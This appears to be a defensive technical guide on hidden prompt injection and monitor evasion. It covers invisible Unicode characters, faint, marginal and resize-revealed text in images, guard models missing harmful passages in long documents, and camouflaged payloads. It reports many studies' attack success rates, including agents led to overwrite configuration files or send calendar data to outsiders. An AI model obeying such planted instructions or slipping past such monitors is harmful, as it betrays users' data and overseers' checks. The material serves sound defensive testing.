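Removing invisible characters is more reliable than relying on a model's judgement. *Normalization* converts different encodings of the same text into one standard form. Unicode's version, for example, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones but leaves zero-width and tag characters in place, so a filter has to remove those separately.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) evaluated such a filter while testing detectors of AI-written text. The filter removed zero-width characters, replaced 47 look-alike letters (such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a") and then applied Unicode's normalization. It exactly restored 97% of the documents with inserted zero-width characters. With the 47-letter list, the filter replaced 61.8% of the substituted letters and did not cause detectors to misclassify more human writing as AI-written. With Unicode's full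 list of look-alikes, it replaced 98.0%, but four of the nine detectors then misclassified more human writing.

A filter also has to cover the right characters. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), Unicode tricks succeeded against a fine-tuned model in 34.9% of cases. A filter fixed in advance, without knowledge of those tricks, lowered this to 23.7%, and one built with knowledge of them lowered it to 1.5%. A team can expect the 1.5% rate against characters on its list, but 23.7% is a better guide for characters it forgot.

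*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) comes close to the simplest approach, which is to remove every invisible character. The monitor's first step always strips zero-width characters, tag characters and direction overrides, on the grounds that they have no legitimate use. Graves rightly disagrees about zero-width characters, which some Indian scripts and many emoji need. A product whose users write in those scripts needs a rule that considers the neighbouring characters.

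| Characters | Legitimate use | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales | Remove everywhere else |
| Zero-width joiners and non-joiners | Combined emoji, Indian scripts, Persian | Keep only next to those characters |
| Variation selectors | Emoji style, variants of some Chinese and Japanese characters | Keep one after a character that has variants |
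| Direction controls | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English | Remove overrides; keep simple marks in those languages |
| Look-alike letters | Ordinary Russian, Greek and other text | Replace only in words that mix alphabets |

If the text has to stay complete, as in source code under review, the software can *escape* the invisible characters by replacing each with a visible label. The label should be the same for every character, because a capable model can still decode the message if the label gives the character's number.

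The software should also log what it removed, from which file and where, because a cleaned file no longer contains any evidence of an attack. Microsoft (2026) found such records useful in email. Its first search for tag characters mostly found the three flags. After it excluded those, most matches came from security software and researchers. On 9 February 2026, the daily count jumped from about 21,000 messages to more than 1.3 million because a phishing campaign had begun using the characters to confuse email filters. The messages Microsoft sampled had no hidden instructions for AI. Checks that didn't rely on the tag characters, such as the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages.

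A team has to clean text before it reaches either the monitor or the target, so that both get the same version. The cleaning should include tool descriptions and text that users paste in. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* points out that people can copy and forward hidden instructions without knowing it. To test the cleaning, a team can put a few tag characters in a harmless file and count them at each stage, since they are invisible on screen.

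Saving an image again with lossy compression usually scrambles the low-order bits. Sun and colleagues found that compression by social media platforms could destroy hidden data, but that attackers could partly get around this by training their method on simulated compression. Strong compression also blurs small print that the model may need. Shrinking the image is risky too, because some images show different content after resizing.

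## Checking images for marginal, faint and scale-dependent text

Most models can't extract text from the low-order bits of an image, but a *vision-language model*, which accepts images as well as text, can easily read words drawn in the picture. An attacker who uses ordinary letters doesn't need the model to decode anything, but does need to keep people from noticing the words. The attacker can put them at the edge of the image, make them small or faint, or build an image in which they appear only after software resizes it.

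Hiding an image's text from people matters only if someone looks at the image. An agent that collects images from the web or a chat channel on its own may process large, clear text that no person sees.

### Position, size and contrast

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai et al., 2026) measured how much hiding the text reduces an attack's success. The researchers took 100 images of documents, each paired with an ordinary user question about its contents, and added one line of text meant to make the model use a tool the user hadn't asked for. An attempt counted only if the model called the intended tool with exactly the intended arguments. For each image, a second model reworded the line in response to the target model's answers, for up to 1,600 tries.

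In the default version, the line ran across the top of the page in the largest type that fitted, on a black background. Each of the other versions changed one of these features.

| Version of the added line | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Centre of the page | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| Left side | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| Right side | 7% | 6% | 45% |
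| 16-pixel type | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| 8-pixel type | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| Background faded about halfway to the page colour | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| Background almost the page colour | 0% | 0% | 77% |

The top of the page was the best position on all three models. The left and right sides were worse than the centre on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but better on GPT-5.5, so edges are not better in general. The models may treat a line at the top as a heading, or the sides may have too little room for a readable sentence. These rates are for the target only, so they don't show whether a monitor overlooks the edges of an image.

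An attacker targeting Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 has to choose between hiding the line and having it obeyed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed a line that almost blended into the page nearly as often as a conspicuous one. A team therefore has to test the model it uses rather than assume that text too faint for people to notice is harmless.

The results don't show whether Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed to read the faint line or read it and ignored it. The difference matters when the same model also serves as a monitor. If GPT-5.5 can't read faint type and a company uses it to check images sent to Gemini 3.1 Pro, it will miss faint instructions that Gemini 3.1 Pro still follows.

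When Chen, Tsai and colleagues reused lines from earlier successful attacks without tailoring them to the image, the attack worked 6% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, compared with 47% after rewording. A company that tests its product with a fixed list of sentences could therefore greatly overestimate how safe the product is. The low success rates for small and faint text may also rise if an attacker tailors the wording to those conditions.

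An attacker doesn't always need access to the exact target. Lines tailored to Claude Opus 4.7 worked on GPT-5.5 in 20% of cases and on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39%. Lines tailored to one document and question also worked on a different document and question with the same model, in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tailored attack succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases on the three models when the goal was to make the model reveal personal details from the system prompt rather than use a tool.

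Images also got past defences that blocked most text attacks. In a simulation of the agent OpenClaw connected to a public Discord channel, a stranger's text message alone never made GPT-5.5 overwrite one of the agent's configuration files, and made Gemini 3.1 Pro do so in 32% of cases. A message with an image succeeded in 90% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then reproduced the attack once on a real OpenClaw agent. In all the tests on commercial models, the image arrived as part of the user's message. The researchers expect the attack to work less well when the image arrives as tool output, because models learn to give tool output less authority, but they didn't test this.

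### The same trade-off in photographs

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, also found that an older model, GPT-4-turbo, was less likely to obey instructions that were better hidden. Their task was easier for the attacker. The model received a photograph without a user request, and the attack succeeded if the model output the attacker's words instead of describing the picture.

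Large, bright text worked in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the wording. With the eight best wordings, success fell to 38% when the text was shrunk to 30% of its original size, to 10% at a fifth and to zero at a tenth. Blending the letters into the background pixel by pixel kept success at or below 10%. The most successful of the less conspicuous versions used a single colour close to that of a plain area of the photo, and worked in 64% of cases. Nagaraja and colleagues report no test with human viewers, so we don't know how many people would have missed that text.

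They suggest that defenders can exploit this trade-off, since text clear enough for the model to read is easier for a person or a simple filter to find. That is reasonable for GPT-4-turbo, but the later results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show it doesn't hold for every model.

Earlier open models show the same pattern. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the attacker's answer in 90% of cases when the text was fully opaque and in 49% when it was a quarter opaque. Many smaller models hardly ever obeyed the text, yet most models could still copy out nearly invisible text when asked. So a model that ignores faint text may well have read it, and its failure to obey can't be used to test what it can see.

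### How resizing can reveal hidden text

Many systems shrink large images before passing them to a model. The quickest methods calculate each new pixel from only a few of the old ones and ignore the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels count can change just those, so that the full-size picture looks almost normal but the shrunken one shows something else.

Suppose software reduces a row of eight pixels to two. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. Every pixel is a light grey of 200 except the third, which the attacker has made black.

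| | First four pixels | Last four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size row | 200, 200, 0, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 |
| Result of sampling the third pixel of each four | 0 | 200 |
| Result of averaging each four | 150 | 200 |

Sampling turns one dark pixel in eight into one in two, and a row of such pixels can form the stroke of a letter. Averaging produces a slightly darker grey instead. To make the average black, the attacker would have to blacken all four pixels in the group, which would also be visible at full size. Averaging gives stronger protection in a real image, where the groups are squares. In a four-by-four square, a single black pixel lowers the average only from 200 to 187.5.

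In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) tested this by hiding a small photo in each of 1,000 large ones. The software shrank the images from 2,000 pixels on a side to 299 using bilinear interpolation, a common method that computes each new pixel from four old ones, so it used only about 9% of the original pixels. An image classifier then recognized the hidden photo 86.6% of the time, about as often as it recognized ordinary photos. With *antialiasing*, which includes many more of the surrounding pixels in each calculation, the rate fell to 0.3%, close to chance. Antialiasing lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photos by about two percentage points and could make resizing large images much slower.

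The attack depends on the image's exact final size. A second classifier, which used 224-pixel images, almost never recognized the hidden photo. At the time, the widely used libraries TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default, and Pillow was harder to attack. One product may use several libraries, so a team should check the settings of each library version it runs.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes the same kind of attack on working AI products. The security company's researchers gave Google's command-line assistant, Gemini CLI, an ordinary-looking image that showed a hidden instruction once it was resized. The assistant then sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an outside email address, because its connection to the automation service Zapier approved every action without asking the user. The attack also worked on Vertex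 AI Studio, Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the agent Genspark.

These were demonstrations from August 2025, without success rates. The researchers first had to send test patterns to work out how each product resized images. That takes some effort, but an attacker has to do it only once per product.

### Text that survives averaging

Averaging doesn't help if the attacker builds the letters out of broad light and dark areas. Suppose another row of eight pixels has the values 100, 240, 110, 230, 30, 170, 40 and 160. Neighbouring pixels differ by at least 120, so at full size the row looks like rough texture. Averaging each half gives 170 and 100, while sampling the third pixel of each half gives 110 and 40. Both methods remove the texture that disguised the difference between the halves, and the second half comes out darker by 70.

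In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to hide sentences in textures such as foliage and woven fabric. They asked four models to describe each picture and any text in it. An image counted as a success only if the model's description omitted the sentence at 512 × 512 pixels and included it at 64 × 64. The success rate on 300 images averaged 58.75%, ranging from 54% for Gemini 3 Flash to 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between.

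The effect mostly disappeared at larger sizes.

| Size after shrinking from 512 × 512 | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues describe 64 × 64 pixels, the size of a small thumbnail, as a stress test, not as what products normally use. Their criterion also covers only models' outputs, so a person might still notice the words at full size or see them by stepping back from the screen.

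Models that read the hidden sentence rarely acted on it. When the images were placed on web pages, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the instruction in 68% of cases, against 37% for the comparison images. It took a harmful action in only 4.0% of cases, against 2.3% for the comparison images. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.7% to 3.7%. With 300 cases, these increases amount to five or six extra actions per model, which could be chance. Models do read different text in these images at the two sizes, but there is little evidence so far that the hidden text can control an agent.

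### Giving the user, the monitor and the target the same image

The most direct defence is to avoid resizing images, and Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking large ones. If software has to change an image, the company advises showing the user the version that the model receives, even in command-line tools. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original image while the model received a smaller version.

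The monitor needs the same version of the image that the target model receives. If it gets the original, it may miss text that appears only in the target's smaller copy. Giving the monitor a smaller copy than the target's to save money can also hide text from it. Shrinking a page to a quarter of its width turns 16-pixel letters into 4-pixel ones, which the monitor probably can't read, while the target still gets them at full size.

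A team that sends images to another company's model may not control the last resizing step. It can shrink each image itself to a size that the provider accepts unchanged, and give the same copy to the monitor and the user. As with documents, it can test this setup by placing a different invented word at each position, size and contrast level, then comparing which words the monitor and the target model can transcribe.

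When resizing is necessary, the team should use area averaging, which gives every pixel equal weight. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) recommend it in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* because it removes the cause of sampling attacks. Trail of Bits warns against relying on the choice of resizing method, and a separate test of defences by Zhao and colleagues supports that caution. The images built from broad light and dark areas succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with area averaging. Blurring and JPEG compression made no real difference either.

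A preview doesn't solve everything. People can overlook faint text in it, and an agent working overnight has nobody to show it to.

### Detecting hidden text in images

Detectors can look for traces of manipulated pixels, text that changes when the image is resized, or instructions in a screenshot. Their published results aren't directly comparable, because each test used different attacks.

| Detector and test | Recall | False alarm rate |
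|---|---|---|
| Frequency check, whole image replaced after resizing (Quiring and colleagues) | 100% | 0% |
| Frequency check, small area changed after resizing (Quiring and colleagues) | about 81% | 1.1% |
| ScaleGuard, text that appears at small sizes (Zhao and colleagues) | 28 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| ScaleGuard, after the attacker adapted once | 11 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| SnapGuard, eight attacks on web agents (Du and colleagues) | 66% | 9% |
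| GPT-4o asked to find injections, same eight attacks | 55% | 0% |

The frequency check works because a sampling attack changes pixels at regular intervals, leaving a pattern that software can calculate in advance and search for. A hidden line of text changes only part of an image, so the more relevant result is the 89.8% accuracy that Quiring and colleagues report for attacks on small areas, although they tested a small black box instead of text. Half the test images were clean and the false alarm rate was 1.1%, which implies that the check caught about 81% of the attacked images.

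An attacker who knows about the frequency check can adapt to defeat it. Another method held up better. It repairs each pixel that the resizing software would use, based on the surrounding pixels, and compares the result with the original image. To fool it, the attacker must also alter the surrounding pixels, which makes the manipulation visible. This method was nearly perfect when the attack replaced the whole image, but versions designed for small areas were less accurate than the frequency check. The researchers recommend using both.

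Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, reads the text in an image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the image if the smaller versions consistently contain text that the large one doesn't. This lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 24%, and from 43% to 15% after the attacker had adapted to the detector once. ScaleGuard raised no false alarms on 70 clean images, but with so few images the true rate could still be about 4%. Reading every image ten times also adds expense and delay, and the researchers give no figures for speed. ScaleGuard isn't designed to catch small print that is readable at full size and vanishes when the image shrinks.

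Varying an image's contrast helps reveal faint text. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for agents that work from screenshots of web pages. The detector runs text recognition on both the original screenshot and a copy with the nearly white areas inverted. It then searches the combined text for phrases that ask for an action, such as clicking a link or entering a password. A separate check flags screenshots with unusually little variation in their fine detail. Adding the inverted copy raised recall from 57% to 66% and false alarms from 8% to 9%. The inversion applies only to nearly white areas, so it won't bring out dark grey text on a black page.

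SnapGuard's averages combine very different results. It caught 82% of one attack that put instructions in ordinary-looking parts of a page, but only 13% of one that subtly altered the pixels of a screenshot. Its false alarm rate was 4% on images with text drawn in them and 14% on ordinary screenshots. At the 14% rate, an agent that takes 20 screenshots during a task would trigger about three false alarms. A team could use each alarm to start a second check, but stopping the agent every time would make the agent nearly useless.

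When asked to look for injections, GPT-4o caught 80% to 93% of the attacks that used written instructions or fake page elements, compared with 70% to 82% for SnapGuard, and raised no false alarms. Its average is lower because it caught almost none of the three attacks that altered pixels without adding readable text. It also took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for SnapGuard. GPT-4o is therefore the better check for hidden text if the agent can wait that long.

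Passing recognized text to an ordinary injection detector did much worse. In tests by Du and colleagues, Meta's PromptGuard caught 7% of the attacks this way, and the best text-only method caught 29%. These rates were low partly because some of the attacks contained no text to recognize.

Text recognition can also help the target model directly. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried several simple defences against lines they had tailored to undefended models.

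| Defence | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 11% | 36% | 14% |
| Halving the resolution and enlarging the image again | 25% | 4% | 57% |
| Adding the recognized text, with injections removed | 19% | 38% | 46% |
| Adding all the recognized text, labelled as untrusted | 6% | 21% | 5% |

Removing the injection from the recognized text wasn't enough, probably because the model still received the original image with the line in it. Labelling all the text as untrusted was the most consistent of these defences, but it still let through a fifth of the attacks on GPT-5.5. The attacker didn't adapt to any of the defences. Adapting had raised success from 6% to 47% on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than in these tests.

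## Measuring what a monitor misses in long inputs

A monitor that receives the same text and images as the target model can still miss harmful content. Long inputs are the obvious place to look for such misses, because developers train and test guard models almost entirely on short texts. To measure these misses, a tester inserts a passage that people have labelled harmful into harmless text, then checks whether the monitor still flags it as the text gets longer, the passage moves and the surrounding material changes.

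### How LongGuard tests guard models

Chen and colleagues built a large test of this kind for *LongGuard*, published in August 2026. They collected about 15,200 passages from 17 public test sets for guard models. Each passage was either a message to a chatbot or a chatbot's reply, labelled harmful or safe. Some of the safe passages sound dangerous because they come from sets that test whether guards wrongly flag harmless text.

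The researchers surrounded each passage with text from English Wikipedia and varied three things:

- the total length, in eight steps from 256 to 32,768 words (roughly a hundred pages)
- the position of the passage, which was at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end
- the filler, which was either random or on a topic similar to the passage

Every passage appeared once with random filler and once with related filler. This made 30,400 inputs, 17,600 of which contained a harmful passage. Chen and colleagues ran these inputs through 15 guard configurations. They used 13 open models and ran two of them at both a strict and a loose setting.

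### Recall by length

Average recall fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768 words, while the share of safe inputs that the guards judged safe fell by only 1.3 percentage points. The table shows eight of the 15 configurations.

| Guard model | Recall at 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False alarm rate, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% | 19% to 20% |
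| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% | 33% to 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% | 15% to 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83% | 78% | 70% | 50% | 32% | 11% to 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% | 8% to 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 7% | 7% to 1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 4% to 0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% | 16% to 43% |

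WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard were almost equally good at catching harmful passages in 256-word inputs. At 32,768 words, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught 69% of them, while WildGuard caught almost none. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the largest model tested, but size can't fully explain the difference, since the much smaller PolyGuard also continued to perform well up to about 4,000 words.

An attacker could often hide harmful content in a document much shorter than a hundred pages. Llama Guard 4 lost more than half of its recall by 1,024 words, which is three or four pages, and WildGuard lost most of its recall by 4,096 words. A company that uses either model to check supplier brochures or contracts would be giving it documents long enough to cause these losses.

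The small average change on safe inputs combines two opposite trends. Most guards raised fewer false alarms as inputs grew because they flagged less of everything. ShieldGemma made no errors on long safe inputs because it passed every long input, harmful or not. A few guards had more false alarms because they stopped giving a readable verdict. WildGuard's verdict was unreadable in about 40% of cases at the longest length, and Chen and colleagues counted each of these as a wrong answer, which accounts for nearly all of its false alarms there. In a real product, the effect would depend on how the surrounding software handles an unreadable verdict. Blocking these files would also stop many harmless ones, while letting them through would help attackers.

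The test may also understate how often false alarms occur on ordinary documents. Before the test, Chen and colleagues ran the Wikipedia text through a set of guard models and discarded every piece that any of them flagged. A real archive contains crime reports, medical records and angry emails that nobody has filtered this way.

An earlier study, *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025), supports the main finding with a different method. Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave three small general-purpose models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. When they added harmless sentences to the same harmful ones, up to a total of 200 sentences, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. The models were fairly good at estimating how many harmful sentences a list contained,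 but worse at picking them out.

### Position and filler

To measure the effect of position, Chen and colleagues averaged recall at the two ends of the input and subtracted the average at the three inner positions. For messages to a chatbot, this gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. For chatbot answers, it grew from almost nothing to 18 points. In answers, recall was highest at the start at every length, while recall at the end became no better than in the middle.

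The gap in detection between positions differed by model. On inputs of about 8,000 to 16,000 words, it was 44 points for NemotronReasoning-4B and about 38 for GuardReasoner-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard detected passages well in all positions. WildGuard and ShieldGemma also had almost no gap, but only because they missed nearly everything. A tester who reports only the gap would therefore group the best guards with the worst.

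Monitors can also miss passages at the end of an input. Average recall for passages at the end of a chatbot message fell from 55% at 16,384 words to 31% at 32,768 words. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that Llama 3 8B detected harmful sentences best in the first third of the input and worst in the last third. Their inputs were only 1,500 tokens long and a quarter of the sentences were harmful, which is very different from a single harmful passage in a long file. Still, together the two studies don't support a rule that monitors are always weakest in the middle. An attacker who wanted to exploit position would have to know which monitor the company runs, and could then test it in advance if it is an open model.

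In LongGuard, harmful passages were slightly easier to detect in filler on a related subject than in random filler, though one might expect the opposite. Average recall was 2 to 4 points higher in the related filler, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the only exception. Chen and colleagues suggest that text on a related topic keeps the guard sensitive to the risk.

The kind of filler mattered more than its topic. The researchers repeated the test on six guards with 800 passages and three new fillers. Between the shortest and longest inputs, average recall fell from 69% to 27% when the filler was chatbot conversations, 84% to 49% when it was program code, and 72% to 39% when it was Chinese Wikipedia. So the fall with length isn't limited to English encyclopedia articles. With only about 50 harmful passages at each length, small differences between fillers could be due to chance.

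### Planted instructions in long documents

LongGuard's harmful passages are mostly content such as dangerous requests and abusive answers. A planted instruction, such as a sentence telling an AI to recommend a supplier, isn't harmful in that sense, so a guard model may not flag it. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested planted instructions in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens.

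| The target's task | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Review a scientific paper | A score of 8 or 9 out of 9 |
| Screen a CV against a job description | A verdict of "qualified" |
| Review a change to a program | Approval |
| Summarize an email thread and draft a reply | The attacker's link in the summary |

For each task, the researchers generated 100 documents with GPT-5 and also collected real ones, such as rejected conference papers and Enron emails. In the tests of detectors and defences, they wrote the payload as if it came from an authority, such as the conference organizers.

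None of the nine detectors had both few false alarms and few misses. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the four tasks, measured on the generated documents.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Injected documents missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
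| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DistilBERT-based detector | 100% | 0% |
| DeBERTa-based detector | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% |

The last four detectors gave the same verdict on every document, so they provided no information. PIShield and Attention Tracker came closest to being useful. PIShield never raised a false alarm but missed 85% of the injected email threads, while Attention Tracker would stop roughly a third of harmless documents. Results on the real documents were similar. Splitting documents into smaller parts reduced misses only by adding false alarms.

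These results don't show how much of the problem comes from length. Prompt Guard caught 38% to 63% of the injected documents in three of the four tasks, more than the 25% it caught among Thienpreecha and Subramanian's one-page PDFs. The wording of the payload or the type of document may have mattered more than length.

Liu and colleagues also tested defences meant to stop Llama 3.1 8B from obeying the payload. On older benchmarks with short inputs, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time against three of these defences. On the long documents, attacks succeeded on average 45% of the time against PromptLocate, which removes the suspected payload after a detector flags the input; 78% against MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of the model trained to ignore planted instructions; and 91% against SecInfer, which uses extra computation when answering.

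The benchmarks in this comparison differ in task as well as length, and the older ones apparently use a weaker attack. The study's text describes a single attack for all the benchmarks, which combines several standard tricks, but the long-document averages match the results for the payload that claims authority. The tables also give conflicting figures, 70% and 97%, for how often the undefended model obeyed that payload in the email task.

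A smaller test on paper reviews isolates the effect of length better. The researchers gave the model only the abstract, then the abstract with two sections of the paper, while keeping the task and the attack the same.

| Attack success rate | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| PromptLocate | 13% | 19% | 56% |
| SecInfer | 92% | 93% | 100% |

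(The full-paper figures come from the main results for paper reviews. The study's own table on length repeats the averages over all four tasks in that row.)

MetaSecAlign failed as the document grew, but SecInfer had already failed on the abstract, the short version of the test. Length therefore can't explain why SecInfer did so much worse here than on the older benchmarks. Without the short version, both failures would have seemed to be caused by document length.

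Many guards were worse at detecting payloads in the middle of the input, but the target model was no less likely to follow them there than at the start. In code reviews, undefended Llama 3.1 8B followed 53% of payloads at the start, 85% in the middle and 87% at the end. In the other tasks, payloads in the middle succeeded at least as often as those at the start. At least with this target, an attacker could therefore exploit a guard that is weak in the middle without making the payload less likely to work on the model. Newer models are also vulnerable in long documents. Without a defence, the payload that claimed authority succeeded in 61% of cases on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over the four tasks. Without any payload, the attacker's preferred outcome occurred in 8% and 10% of cases.

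### Payloads that sound like the document

A monitor can miss a payload in a short document too. In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, Pai tested this in May 2026 with 45 tasks based on financial, legal and general documents of 200 to 400 words. One set of payloads were blatant commands. For the other set, a model read each document and wrote the same demand in the document's vocabulary and style, presented as an expert's conclusion.

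The monitors were general-purpose models given three examples of blatant injections and two clean documents. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 93.8% of the blatant payloads and 9.7% of the camouflaged ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged all of the blatant payloads and 55.6% of the camouflaged ones. The guard model Llama Guard 3 caught 11% of the blatant payloads and none of the camouflaged ones, although Pai had to use substitutes for the original camouflaged texts in that test.

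These misses were misjudgements, since the documents were too short for a monitor to overlook the payload. Llama 3.1 8B judged the document "clean" with high confidence in 118 of its 122 misses, so making it pay more attention to the passage would probably not have helped. Showing the monitor one camouflaged example from each field raised Gemini's detection rate from 55% to 90%, but Llama's only from 11% to 19%. Pai didn't vary the position of the payload.

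Camouflage didn't always make the target model less likely to follow the payload. Gemini followed 66% of the camouflaged payloads and 55% of the blatant ones, while Llama followed 12% and 19%. If Gemini were both monitor and target, a payload that imitated the document would be more likely to escape detection and more likely to be followed.

A test that uses only blatant payloads will overestimate recall against a careful attacker. Blatant payloads are still better for measuring the effect of length, because the monitor flags them when they appear alone, so a miss in a long input must come from the surrounding text or the length. Testers should include both blatant and subtle payloads and report the results separately.

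### Cloudflare's tests on real malicious scripts

Attackers have already tried to influence AI classifiers with text planted in long files. *Adversarial deception* (2026), by the internet company Cloudflare, describes scripts the company found on its network in March 2026. The scripts contained thousands of lines of comments written to assure any AI reviewer that the code was safe. Computers ignore comments when running a program.

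Cloudflare then took 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive, added varying numbers of such comments, and had seven AI models, which it doesn't name, classify them in 18,400 calls. An earlier test on short extracts had suggested that the comments mostly made the models suspicious. The results with whole scripts were more mixed. In the most vulnerable model, as few as 20 comments lowered the detection rate from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 comments, some models became suspicious again, and one flagged 91% of the scripts.

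Across all models, detection averaged 67% without planted comments, 53% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a small proportion of comments works best for the attacker. But the same number of comments is a smaller proportion of a larger file, and large files were hard to classify even without comments, so file size may explain some of the drop to 53%.

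Script size had the largest effect in the study. The models detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, which consisted mostly of harmless library code. Cloudflare attributes this partly to dilution. However, the models' input limits ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes, so none of them could have received a 3-megabyte script in full. Cloudflare shortened 47 of the scripts to fit and may have cut the malicious code out of some of them.

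All the scripts were malicious, so these tests can't show how often the models would flag harmless ones. A model that detects 99% of scripts full of comments may be flagging every script with such comments. That would be a reasonable rule, but the detection rate would then tell us little about how well the model reads code. Cloudflare also excluded malformed answers when it calculated detection rates by comment share, whereas Chen and colleagues counted such answers as errors. Two of the strongest models often returned garbled text or refused to answer when a script had 1,000 or more comments.

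### Controls for testing a monitor

A long file with a payload, run once through the monitor, produces a result that could have several causes. The following comparisons separate them.

**Testing the payload alone** shows whether the monitor can recognize the passage at all. At lengths of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, six of Chen and colleagues' guards had an average recall of 48%. When the researchers blocked the guards' access to the filler, recall rose to 70%. The guards still missed 30% of the passages, so removing the filler would have fixed fewer than half of the original misses.

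One control is to run the monitor on the filler alone. If the monitor flags the filler without the payload, flagging the two together may have nothing to do with the payload. When Chen and colleagues gave the same six guards only a piece of filler as long as the payload, the guards still flagged 24% of the inputs. Those fragments were unnatural, so the rate on complete harmless documents may be different. An even better control is to replace the payload with a harmless passage of the same kind, which shows whether the monitor reacts to the content or only to an abrupt change of subject.

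**Copies of the payload.** Repeating the payload until it fills the input makes the input long without adding harmless text. In LongGuard, average recall on such inputs fell from 85% at the shortest length to 68% at the longest. In the matching test with filler, it fell from 76% to 25%. Length alone therefore lowered recall somewhat, but the harmless text lowered it more.

Many systems silently truncate inputs that exceed the monitor's limit. The tester should compare the number of tokens sent with the number the monitor processed, and confirm that the payload is in the part the monitor received.

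The test also needs a one-sentence-at-a-time comparison like the one Ghorbanpour and Fraser used, because a monitor can do well on short inputs by flagging too much. On single comments from Wikipedia discussions, Llama 3 8B caught 98% of the toxic ones, but its results imply that it also flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. If such a monitor flags text less readily in long inputs, its recall will fall even if it distinguishes harmful from harmless text as well as before. If the monitor gives a score, the tester should save it. Lowering the threshold for long inputs might recover some of the lost recall, and the tester can use the saved scores to count the extra false alarms this would cause.

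A team can use its own records to choose which lengths to test, including the typical input, the longest one and a few lengths in between. The same payloads should appear at every length and position, so that a difficult payload doesn't make one position look worse than another. With 100 documents in each condition, the 95% margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points, as Liu and colleagues calculate for their own test. A test of this size can detect a gap of 31 points but not one of 5. Four times as many documents would halve the margin.

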